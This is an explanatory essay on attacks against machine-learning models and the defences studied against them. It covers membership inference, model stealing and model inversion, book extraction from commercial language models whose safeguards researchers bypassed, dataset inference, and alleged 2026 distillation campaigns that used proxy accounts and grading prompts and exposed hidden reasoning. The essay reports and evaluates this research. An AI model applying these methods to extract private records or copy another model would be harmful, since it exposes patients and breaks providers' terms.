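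A customer can prepare for the game by training a practice model. In Liu, Wen and colleagues' method, the insurer would collect records similar to the hospital group's, train its own diagnostic model on half of them, and then query that model about all of them. Because the insurer knows which half it used for training, it can train a second program to distinguish the model's answers about those records from its answers about the rest. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The insurer then sends the applicant's measurements to the firm's service and passes the answer to the second program.

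The game also links membership inference to attribute inference. If the insurer knows everything in a patient's record except a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can fill in each answer and test both versions for membership. Salem and colleagues cite a proof that any attribute inference attack can be turned into a membership inference attack with the same advantage. A model that resists membership inference therefore resists attribute inference too. No such link exists for property inference, because a model can protect every individual record and still reveal a statistic about the whole training set.

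### Average patients and unusual ones

The referee picks z at random, so the advantage describes the risk to an average patient. If the record is fixed in advance, the game measures the risk to that patient, and if the adversary chooses it, the game measures the worst case. These risks can differ greatly. For example, a model would probably misdiagnose a patient with a very unusual combination of measurements unless it had trained on that patient's record, so a correct diagnosis strongly suggests that the record was in the training data.

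An attack that flags 1 per cent of members and 0.01 per cent of non-members has an advantage of only 0.0099. If members and non-members are equally common, it guesses correctly just 50.5 per cent of the time, but 99 of every 100 people it flags are members. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how many members an attack can identify while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

The answer also depends on how common members are among applicants. If only one applicant in a thousand had been a patient, about 9 in 100 flagged applicants would be members. The insurer would need a rough idea of what proportion of all applicants had been patients before it could interpret the result.

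### Nine salaries

Suppose an employer offers a "model" that takes no input and returns the average salary of a department's nine employees, which is 50,000. One query is enough to copy it exactly, because a program that always prints 50,000 gives the same output.

The thief now knows that the nine salaries add up to 450,000, but does not know any individual salary. All nine people could earn 50,000, or one could earn 250,000 and the other eight 25,000 each.

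Then a tenth person joins and the model returns 53,000. The ten salaries add up to 10 × 53,000 = 530,000, so the new salary is

530,000 − 450,000 = 80,000

Neither answer reveals a salary by itself. The subtraction works only if the adversary knows that the number of people rose from nine to ten and that nobody else's pay changed. It exposes a particular person only if the adversary also knows who joined.

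Someone who knew eight of the original salaries could find the ninth from the first answer alone. Salem and colleagues' reconstruction game assumes this kind of adversary, who knows every record in D except one. Because this adversary knows more than the one in membership inference, a model can resist membership inference and still be vulnerable to reconstruction.

If the model rounded its answers to the nearest thousand, a thief could still copy them exactly, but the new salary could be anywhere from 70,500 to 89,500.

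Real models also change, as their owners add new data or delete records at people's request. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) discusses an attack that estimates a deleted record from the change in a simple model. The researchers who developed the attack judged its success by checking the estimate against the deleted record, which a real attacker would not have. The salary calculation needs no such check because only one number fits both answers, but with a complicated model, many different records might explain the same change.

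### Who is harmed, and how much success is enough?

The firm loses customers when someone makes a good copy of its diagnostic model. A successful membership attack harms a patient, who has no contract with the firm and may never find out. The hospital group and the firm may then face lawsuits. Even if the firm retrains its model, the insurer keeps what it learned about the patient.

The two adversaries need different prior knowledge. The rival doesn't need to know anything about real people, since it can copy the logistic regression using invented patients. The insurer needs the applicant's actual measurements. It also needs other records like those in D to learn how the model's answers differ for people whose records were not used to train it.

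The rival's copy succeeds if f̂(x) = f(x) on most inputs. If it agrees with the firm's model on 99 patients out of 100, the rival has little reason to care which patient is the exception. An attack on the training data, however, might expose one patient in 1,000 and reveal nothing about the rest. The attack would fail by any average measure, but that patient would lose as much privacy as if it had exposed everyone.

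Extracting a single record from the training set, such as one doctor's note, can therefore be enough for a breach, whereas a rival needs many answers to build a copy of the model.

### Do the two weaknesses go together?

*ML-Doctor* found that models more vulnerable to stealing tended to be less vulnerable to membership inference, even though both attacks use the model's answers. Liu, Wen and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers, using five designs on each of four collections of pictures. They divided each collection into four equal parts, so that an attacker could have pictures of the same kind as those in the target's training set without having the same pictures. To steal a model, the attacker queried it with these pictures. Across the 20 models, the success rates of stealing and membership inference had a correlation of −0.821, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

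The results for the simplest of the five designs show the pattern:

| Pictures | Target's accuracy on training pictures | Target's accuracy on new pictures | Correct membership guesses | Copy's agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 100% | 90.3% | 55.9% | 93.2% |
| Faces, sorted by race | 100% | 81.8% | 62.6% | 90.7% |
| Celebrity faces, sorted by make-up and expression | 100% | 70.7% | 64.5% | 80.3% |
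| Animals and vehicles | 100% | 51.7% | 77.4% | 66.3% |

Every target model had learned its training pictures perfectly, so the drop in accuracy on new pictures measures overfitting, or how much a model has memorised its examples instead of learning something more general. An overfitted model is noticeably more confident about the pictures it memorised, which helps a membership attacker. It is also harder to copy, because its behaviour depends heavily on particular pictures that the thief doesn't have.

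The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 20 models came from only four collections of different sizes. The thief could send about 3,250 pictures of animals and vehicles, but about 50,000 celebrity faces. Size can't explain the whole pattern, because with only about 5,500 pictures the thief copied the race classifier better than the celebrity one. Liu, Wen and colleagues also tracked models trained on each of the two face collections. Between 10 and 100 passes through the training set, membership inference became more accurate and the copies became less faithful. This is better evidence that overfitting is responsible, because the pictures stayed the same.

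Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SecurityNet*, tried both attacks on models that others had trained and published, drawn from a collection of 910. Membership inference again worked better on models that overfitted more, but it was often weak against well-tuned ones. One of the stronger attacks scored about 0.565 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against models that classified house numbers or the ten kinds of everyday object in CIFAR-10. The same attack scored above 0.8 in almost every case against models that sorted birds into species.

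The trade-off from *ML-Doctor* mostly held between collections. The house-number and CIFAR-10 models resisted membership inference but were easy to copy, while the bird models were vulnerable to membership inference but hard to copy. Models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, however, were fairly resistant to both attacks. Their copies were 36.3 per cent accurate on average, compared with 73.1 per cent for the targets.

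Within four of the collections, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate targets produced less accurate copies, with correlations between −0.603 and −0.873. In *ML-Doctor*, more accurate targets overfitted less and were easier to copy. Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate targets were easier to copy only among poorly tuned models from security research, where the correlation was +0.998. Improving an already well-tuned model may therefore reduce both the risk of model theft and the risk of exposing training data. The trade-off seems to describe differences between tasks, so making a given model harder to steal does not necessarily expose its training data.

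*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that most attacks became more accurate as the gap between training and test accuracy, a sign of overfitting, widened. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that some training records remained vulnerable even in models that had not overfitted. If the diagnostic firm checked only the overall gap, it could miss the patients at greatest risk.

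### What language models give away

A language model can reproduce its training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a few words from the start of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to avoid including coincidences.

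The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

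These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the services. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had memorised heavily, according to earlier research, but most of their attempts still recovered 10 per cent or less. But they recovered nearly the whole text of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright. They notified the companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

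*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that low membership risk is neither necessary nor sufficient for low extraction risk, so a developer may not be able to measure extraction risk with a membership test. Membership inference depends on how much training raised the probability of a passage, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training.

Suppose training on a certain book raises a model's chance of correctly completing a famous sentence from 50 to 60 per cent. The small increase is weak evidence that the book was in D, but a customer can expect to see the sentence within a couple of attempts. Suppose instead that training raises the probability of a patient's phone number from one in ten billion to one in a million. This 10,000-fold increase is strong evidence that the number was in D, but a customer would need about a million attempts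 to see it.

Liu, Evans and Xiong propose a measure based on the attacker's effort. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if a customer needs at least 2ᵇ queries, on average, to make it output any protected passage of l tokens. If b is 0, a single query may be enough, and if b is 20, the customer needs at least about a million.

To estimate b, they run the model on the protected text and record each true token's rank among the model's next-token predictions. A token ranked r-th can have a probability of at most 1/r, however the customer adjusts the service's randomness settings. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on the passage's probability. For a four-token passage whose tokens rank 1, 1, 2 and 3, the limit is 1/6, so b is log₂ 6, or about 2.6.

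This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since a real customer would not know the ranks. Liu, Evans and Xiong also tested it on openly available models, not on live services. Their results suggest that the two attacks threaten partly different texts. Repetitive material such as form emails was often easy to extract. Membership inference worked best on passages that the model predicted much better than a similar model not trained on them did.

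### When is a match evidence of memory?

Some passages were easy to get out of these models even though the models had never trained on them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, would not call this extraction, because a model can't have memorised what it never saw. Their example is a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

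Cooper and colleagues therefore compare each passage with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. Each gets a score for how readily the model produces it. With N of these comparison passages, the test calculates

p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If a suspect passage scores higher than all 99 comparison passages, its p-value is 0.01. A low p-value is evidence that the passage was in the training set, but a high one doesn't rule this out, since the model may have memorised the passage even if the chosen prompt doesn't reveal it.

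They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Given the preceding text, the model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training set and 1.84 per cent of passages from articles outside it. About 24 per cent of the apparent extractions were therefore probably just predictable text.

Longer passages are much better evidence of memorisation. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave comparison passages such low probabilities that a suspect passage could count as memorised with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. But a customer could never send enough queries to see a passage that unlikely. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if the model has memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

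The required length of a match now matters in copyright disputes. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, reports that people involved in current or possible lawsuits had asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. That paper claims that commercial models, after extra training on other books, can reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. By Cooper's account, this figure counts matches of only five words, from anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt. The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could give away some of the wording.

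Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. Cooper also helped write the study of commercial models and the study of comparison passages, so has a stake in how researchers measure extraction. Still, the Wikipedia results support the objection. If about a quarter of ten-token matches are coincidences, a measure built on five-word matches needs a comparison with unseen books, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not include one.

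### How serious are these attacks in practice?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that most attacks on training data are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests, and that developers may be giving up accuracy for protection they don't need. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiments.

Its main argument about membership inference is that the result is uncertain unless D covers a whole population, because a person can plausibly claim that a matching record belongs to someone else. If D does cover everyone, membership is no secret. An attacker who finds several matching records learns a diagnosis only if all of them share it. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership can be revealing when everyone in D has the same sensitive condition.

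In the hospital example, D contains both sick and healthy patients, so membership would reveal only that the applicant had been a patient. The argument about deniability is less convincing. It works against an insurer that knows only the applicant's age, sex and postcode, which many people might share. If the insurer has thirty exact measurements, they are unlikely to match another patient's by coincidence. A strong suspicion may also be enough for the insurer to raise the premium.

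Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote of many membership attacks. None of the attacks gave reliable results with a reasonable amount of computation against a model that was accurate and not overfitted. The low scores against well-tuned models in *SecurityNet* are consistent with this, but those scores are averages over all the records and can hide the few people whom an attack identifies reliably.

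The case against reconstruction is stronger. An attacker could in principle recover D by testing every possible record for membership, but even if each of the thirty measurements could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁰ records, far too many to test. The attacker could test only the most likely records, but these tend to be the least revealing. Property inference yields a statistic about the whole training set, which rarely exposes any particular patient, although the hospital group might still prefer to keep it private.

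Domingo-Ferrer's last objection is that attackers usually can't tell whether a reconstruction is genuine. This matters a great deal for private records, because a stranger who gets what looks like a doctor's note from a language model has no original to compare it with, and the model may have made it up. The objection hardly applies to published books, because the publisher can check the output against the printed text. The experiments on commercial models are strong evidence that these models can leak copyrighted work, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could use them to discover an unknown patient's medical history.

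## Can a copied model lead to the training data, or the data to the model?

If the insurer buys the rival's copy of the diagnostic model, it can read the copy's parameters, run it as often as it likes for free, and try any new attack that researchers publish. The firm sees none of this, and shutting down its service wouldn't stop the insurer from using the copy to attack the hospital group's records.

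However, the insurer can find only information that the copy retained. If the rival had no other source of information about D, its copy can't contain anything about a patient that the firm's answers didn't already reveal. The insurer still benefits from having the copy because it can search it cheaply and in private.

### Copying a model to recover faces

Tramèr and colleagues tried this in 2016 on a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. For any picture, the model returned a probability for each person. Each class was a single person, so model inversion produced a picture of that person's face.

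An attacker who has the parameters can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the probability. A customer has to estimate this by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers, and needs each round of answers to choose the next pictures. Recovering one recognisable face this way took about 20,600 queries. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose all their queries in advance, copied the model from the answers, and inverted the copy on their own computer. The last row of the table prices the queries at the diagnostic firm's rate of a twentieth of a cent each.

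| | Inverting the service directly | Copying the model first |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for all 40 faces | About 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | About 11 hours |
| Price of all 40 faces | About $400 | About $21 |

The faces looked the same as those Tramèr and colleagues obtained with the true parameters. The paper gives 41,216 as the number of both equations and queries, but each answer contains 40 probabilities, so the real number of queries may have been lower.

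Copying the model first takes twice as many queries as attacking it directly if the attacker wants a single face, but fewer if the attacker wants three or more. Using fewer queries saves time as well as money. If a service allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, the direct attack would take more than two years, but the copying would take only six weeks. The direct attack also leaves a log of pictures that gradually come to resemble the target. If the attacker copies the model first, the log looks the same whoever the target is.

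The attacker recovered recognisable pictures of everyone in the training set, and the data owner could not have limited the damage once the attacker had the copy. But the model was very simple, with one layer and about 412,000 parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues could copy it almost exactly. Copying a large model today usually produces a much rougher imitation.

### A model that contains its training records

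Some models include training records among their parameters, so anyone who recovers the parameters gets the records too. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with kernel logistic regression. Where an ordinary logistic regression uses w·x + β, the kernel version compares the input x with stored training examples x₁, …, xₛ:

score = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₛK(x, xₛ) + β

The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and each α sets how much one stored example affects the output. A diagnostic model of this kind would classify new patients by their similarity to particular earlier patients.

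In the first experiment, the model sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes and stored 20 of its training images, each with 64 pixels. The attacker knew how many images it stored but not what they looked like. That left 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixels (20 × 64), 200 weights (20 × 10) and 10 constants. Tramèr and colleagues solved 50,000 equations, which takes 5,000 queries because each answer gives ten probabilities. The search started from random noise and ended with recognisable versions of individual training images.

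The second model stored all 1,257 of its training images, but the attacker looked for only ten. Because this guess was too low, the recovered images resembled the average digit of each class and revealed much less about any single image. A guess that is too high does no harm in principle, because the solution can give the extra images a weight of zero. However, a search for all 1,257 images would have involved 93,028 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't report such a search.

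If the diagnostic firm had used such a model, the rival might have obtained patients' measurements even though it wanted only the diagnoses. None of the services in the 2016 comparison offered kernel logistic regression, so the experiments give little evidence of how often this happens.

### What a distilled copy inherits

Some researchers have proposed distillation as a way to protect privacy, because a distilled student doesn't store its teacher's training records and the person who trains it may never have seen them. A company would train a teacher on private records, distil it with public data and release only the student. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this protection in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They point out that the results also apply to model extraction, where the copy is the student.

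Their version of membership inference also uses practice models. The attacker trains many teachers, half of them with the record in question and half without, and distils a student from each. The attacker then checks which group's answers about the record are closer to the real student's answer.

On average, the attack was less accurate against students than against their teachers. But for 5 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, distillation lowered its accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. For 5 per cent of the hospital records in Texas100, the drop was less than 4 points. The patients who were easiest to identify from the teacher also tended to be the easiest to identify from the student.

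Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73 per cent accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot, using its answers about ten other pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds. Most of the rest had similar red colours, and training on the parrot made the teacher more likely to treat them as birds. In the same way, the rival's saved answers about invented patients might reveal that a real patient was in the training data, even if the rival never entered that patient's measurements.

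The attack takes a lot of computation because it requires training about a hundred practice models. Jagielski and colleagues could do this because their image models trained in under 15 seconds, but an attacker can't do the same with a large language model.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, used attacks on language models that need less computation. They trained each teacher on 5,500 private examples and distilled it into student models using 5,500 different ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the best attacks scored 0.98 against the teacher GPT-2 XL and about 0.68 against its largest student, and smaller students leaked less.

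None of the six distillation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested protects the teacher's private data, but the remaining leak may be of little use to someone like the insurer. The attack on the teacher correctly flagged 62 per cent of the private examples when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of outside ones. At the same error rate, attacks on the GPT-2 students correctly flagged only about 1.6 per cent of the private examples on average. That average includes some weak attacks, so the best would do better. Students trained on the teacher's written replies, which are all that many customers can get, leaked more at low error rates than students trained by the other methods.

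Verbatim text seems to pass to students even less often. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model given 50 tokens of it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size did not memorise when trained directly on the same text. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities memorised 18 of these, and one that learned from the teacher's written output memorised 50.

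Borkar and colleagues explain that a small student model can't match its teacher's confidence on difficult passages, and that training on probabilities lets it stay less confident. Their figures probably overstate what would carry over to a stolen copy, because the first student was trained on the same passages as the teacher, and the second on text the teacher generated from the openings of those passages. An outsider wouldn't have those openings to send to the teacher.

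*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 12 teacher-student pairs of language models. Overall attack accuracy was similar, but training records were easier to identify from the students than from the teachers. This is consistent with the rule that a copy can't reveal more than its source, because the rule limits the best possible attack and the comparison used only three attacks. The rule also applies only if all the student's information about the records came from the teacher.

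A copy therefore tends to leak less than the original if it is smaller or less faithful, or if its maker's queries had little in common with D. An exact copy, such as the rival's logistic regression, leaks exactly as much as the original.

### From the data to the model

Knowledge of D also helps people copy a model, as the experiments with image classifiers showed. Duddu and colleagues count having data distributed like D as a separate advantage from having some of D's records, so even a leak that looks harmless can help. If the rival learned what share of the hospital group's patients were over 65, it could invent more realistic patient records to use in copying a neural network.

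A thief who obtained all of D, including the diagnoses, could train a model without querying the service. That model might be as accurate as the firm's, but it would make somewhat different mistakes.

### Recognising a stolen model by its training data

The owner of a model can use D as well, to test whether somebody has stolen the model. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, start from the observation that a classifier usually places its training records far from the decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. A copy may inherit some of this pattern. In the hospital example, the test would go as follows:

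1. The firm takes a patient's record and alters it step by step in a random direction until its own model changes the diagnosis. The distance travelled shows how far the record was from the boundary. The firm repeats this in 30 directions.
2. It does the same for other patients from D and for patients outside D, and trains a small program to tell the two groups apart by these distances.
3. It measures the distances again on the rival's model, using only the diagnoses that the rival's service returns, and gives them to the program.
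4. A statistical test compares the program's scores for the two groups. If they differ enough, the firm declares the model stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The method works even when the difference is too small to identify any single patient, because the firm can combine many records. Maini and colleagues analysed a simple linear model trained on 50,000 records. An attacker trying to tell whether one record was in the training set would be right about 53 per cent of the time, but an owner using the whole set to tell whether a model had trained on it would almost always be right.

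They then tested real image classifiers, using ten private pictures at a time. The table gives approximate p-values, and a small p-value is evidence of theft.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the stolen dataset | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Copied from the target's probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Copied from the target's labels | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Trained independently | 0.675 | 1 |

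On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, ten pictures were not enough to detect a model copied through queries. The owner could detect most kinds of theft using more pictures, usually fewer than 50, at no more than a 1 per cent risk of a false accusation. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) extends dataset inference to encoders, which convert inputs into lists of numbers instead of sorting them into classes.

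The traces of training data that reveal a model was stolen are the same kind that reveal a patient's record was in that data. But protecting patients' privacy doesn't necessarily rule out the test for theft, because the firm can pool evidence from many patients, while the insurer wants to learn about only one.

To test the rival's service, however, the firm would have to send it altered versions of real patients' records. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) warns that, for this reason, the method may not suit fields such as health care. The firm would also need the hospital group's help, because the group has taken its records back. A court or another neutral arbitrator could run the test if both sides handed over their models, which would at least keep the records away from the rival.

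### False accusations

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* also found that the test produced false positives for models trained independently on different records from the same distribution. If another software firm trained a model on records of similar patients from a different hospital, that model might be wrongly identified as stolen. A thief could escape detection by retraining the copy to change its decision boundaries, but the copy would lose 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

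A dishonest accuser can deliberately produce false positives. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a judge who compares an accuser's model with a suspect's. The accuser alters its training records slightly so that its own model places them unusually far from the decision boundary. Such alterations often have the same effect on other models for the same task, so the suspect's model also appears to have been trained on the records. The paper makes this harder for the accuser by requiring it to register its evidence before the suspect's model exists.

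False accusations succeeded against independent models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and against Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition. Dataset inference found no sign that Rekognition had been trained on the accuser's data when the evidence was honest, but it gave a score of 99.9 out of 100 when the evidence was altered. The judge's threshold was 20 at most. Preparing the false evidence took less than 14 minutes, not counting the time to train some helper models. Five other ownership tests failed in the same way under the threshold that Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider most sensible, and *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that later methods are vulnerable too.

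The judge could train several independent models and reject any accusation that would also apply to them. Letting the judge choose the test records wouldn't help with dataset inference, because the accuser could alter its whole training set beforehand.

Even when everyone is honest, if a model was trained on the same data, the test classifies it as stolen. If the hospital group licensed its records to two software firms, each firm could use the test to accuse the other, although neither had copied anything. A positive result is therefore better evidence for the hospital group than for either firm. Maini and colleagues suggest using the test to check whether a developer has used sensitive data for an undeclared purpose, such as the diagnostic firm's suspected second product.

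## When does a paying customer count as an adversary?

Suppose one of the clinics keeps every answer it gets from the diagnostic service, because its doctors may have to justify their decisions later. After two years the firm doubles its prices. The clinic's manager realises that they now hold the measurements of 20,000 patients, each with the model's probability, and hires a programmer to train a copy of the model on them. The clinic only ever sent queries it needed for real patients, and it sends no more to make the copy.

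End-users and adversaries may send identical queries, so Rigaki and Garcia distinguish them by purpose. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, also considers permission, defining an attacker as someone who intends to extract a model's capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. Carlini and colleagues were not attackers under this definition, because they had OpenAI's permission when they attacked its models. Nor is a clinic that lends its login to the practice next door, because it breaks its contract without copying anything. The clinic with 20,000 saved answers is an attacker if its contract forbids training a model on them, but only from the day its manager had the idea. The firm could not have identified it from its queries, because it was still an ordinary customer when it sent them.

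### What the terms of service forbid

Model owners have mostly relied on contracts rather than intellectual property law, according to *Distilling the arguments down*, a newsletter post on AI and copyright. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. Anthropic also restricts who may buy. It offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

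Different people break each of these rules. A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to fix a spreadsheet breaks the regional rule but has extracted nothing. A Californian company that trains a competing model on OpenAI's replies breaks the rule on output, even if it registered under its own name and paid in full.

It can also be unclear what counts as developing a competing model. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* reports gasps in the courtroom. Checking a model's answers against a competitor's is different from training on the competitor's answers, but developers can use the results to guide the next round of training.

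Grading raises the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a malicious customer can ask a strong model to grade answers and explain its method, then train another model on the explanations. It adds that common methods of adversarial distillation may also have benign uses. For example, a school might ask Claude to mark essays against a list of criteria and give reasons. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks of this type to use Claude's scores as rewards in training.

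### Why honest use can look like extraction

Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen in these campaigns. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic concedes that such a prompt may seem harmless by itself. Hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaign by sending variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

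Counting queries per account would have revealed much less. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to the three Chinese companies, but these came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. A programmer who works with Claude all day could reach that in a few weeks. Links between accounts were better evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic followed identical patterns with coordinated timing.

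Honest accounts can be linked too. A university might pay for 500 students with one card and set them all the same exercise on the same evening. An insurer might send one prompt a million times, changing only the claim it wants summarised. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Caliber* that heavy legitimate use and extraction spread over many accounts can overlap in the number of queries and the kinds of input. Providers therefore set their detectors cautiously and miss some extraction.

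Model owners have good reason to be cautious about treating a customer as an adversary. If one account in 1,000 is extracting the model, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts will flag about ten honest customers for every extractor it catches.

### The accusations

American officials were accusing DeepSeek before American AI companies published any figures. In January 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model on knowledge distilled from OpenAI's, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026 Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees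 had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions, Just Security reports. Anthropic published its account on 23 February.

The main accusations since then are these:

| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges with Claude |
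| April | White House | Chinese entities | Industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | The "largest known distillation attack" on its models |
| July | White House | Moonshot AI | Covert distillation of Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | The four companies above, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens extracted since late 2024 |
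| 30 September | OpenAI | People working for Moonshot AI | A coordinated campaign to extract hidden reasoning |

ASIS International covered the April memorandum. Uren (2026) covered the charge against Alibaba in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and Johnson (2026) covered the charge about Kimi K3 in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

Anthropic gave the most detail about purpose. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the campaign was meant to improve. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they have no reason to coordinate the switch.

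Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the broadest charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

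Some of the advisory's details are odd. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both its models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its parameters for anyone to download and build on. They also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software. This is an intended use of the tool, although Anthropic's regional rule would still forbid it.

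The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the service as much as they can, and for traffic as heavy as a large enterprise's. A start-up whose product had just become popular would match both descriptions.

OpenAI's case shows how few prompts each account may need to send. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They had induced the model to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, without breaking into anything. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this.

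OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, and that it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons".

### The replies

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Johnson was still seeking a comment from Moonshot when the OpenAI story ran. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to say nothing even if it is innocent.

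Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The warning is a response to the proposed penalties and doesn't help settle whether the campaigns happened as described.

### How much did distillation contribute?

The agencies infer that distillation is central to these companies' work from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A campaign's scale is evidence of how badly a company wanted the replies, but it doesn't measure how much the company's model improved. Using Anthropic's February figures, Interconnects judged that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges could have meaningfully improved a model, but that DeepSeek's were negligible. The agencies' allegations cover a longer period and more American models,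 so the two assessments don't directly contradict each other. Still, calling distillation "the core" is a much stronger claim than the February figures support, at least for DeepSeek.
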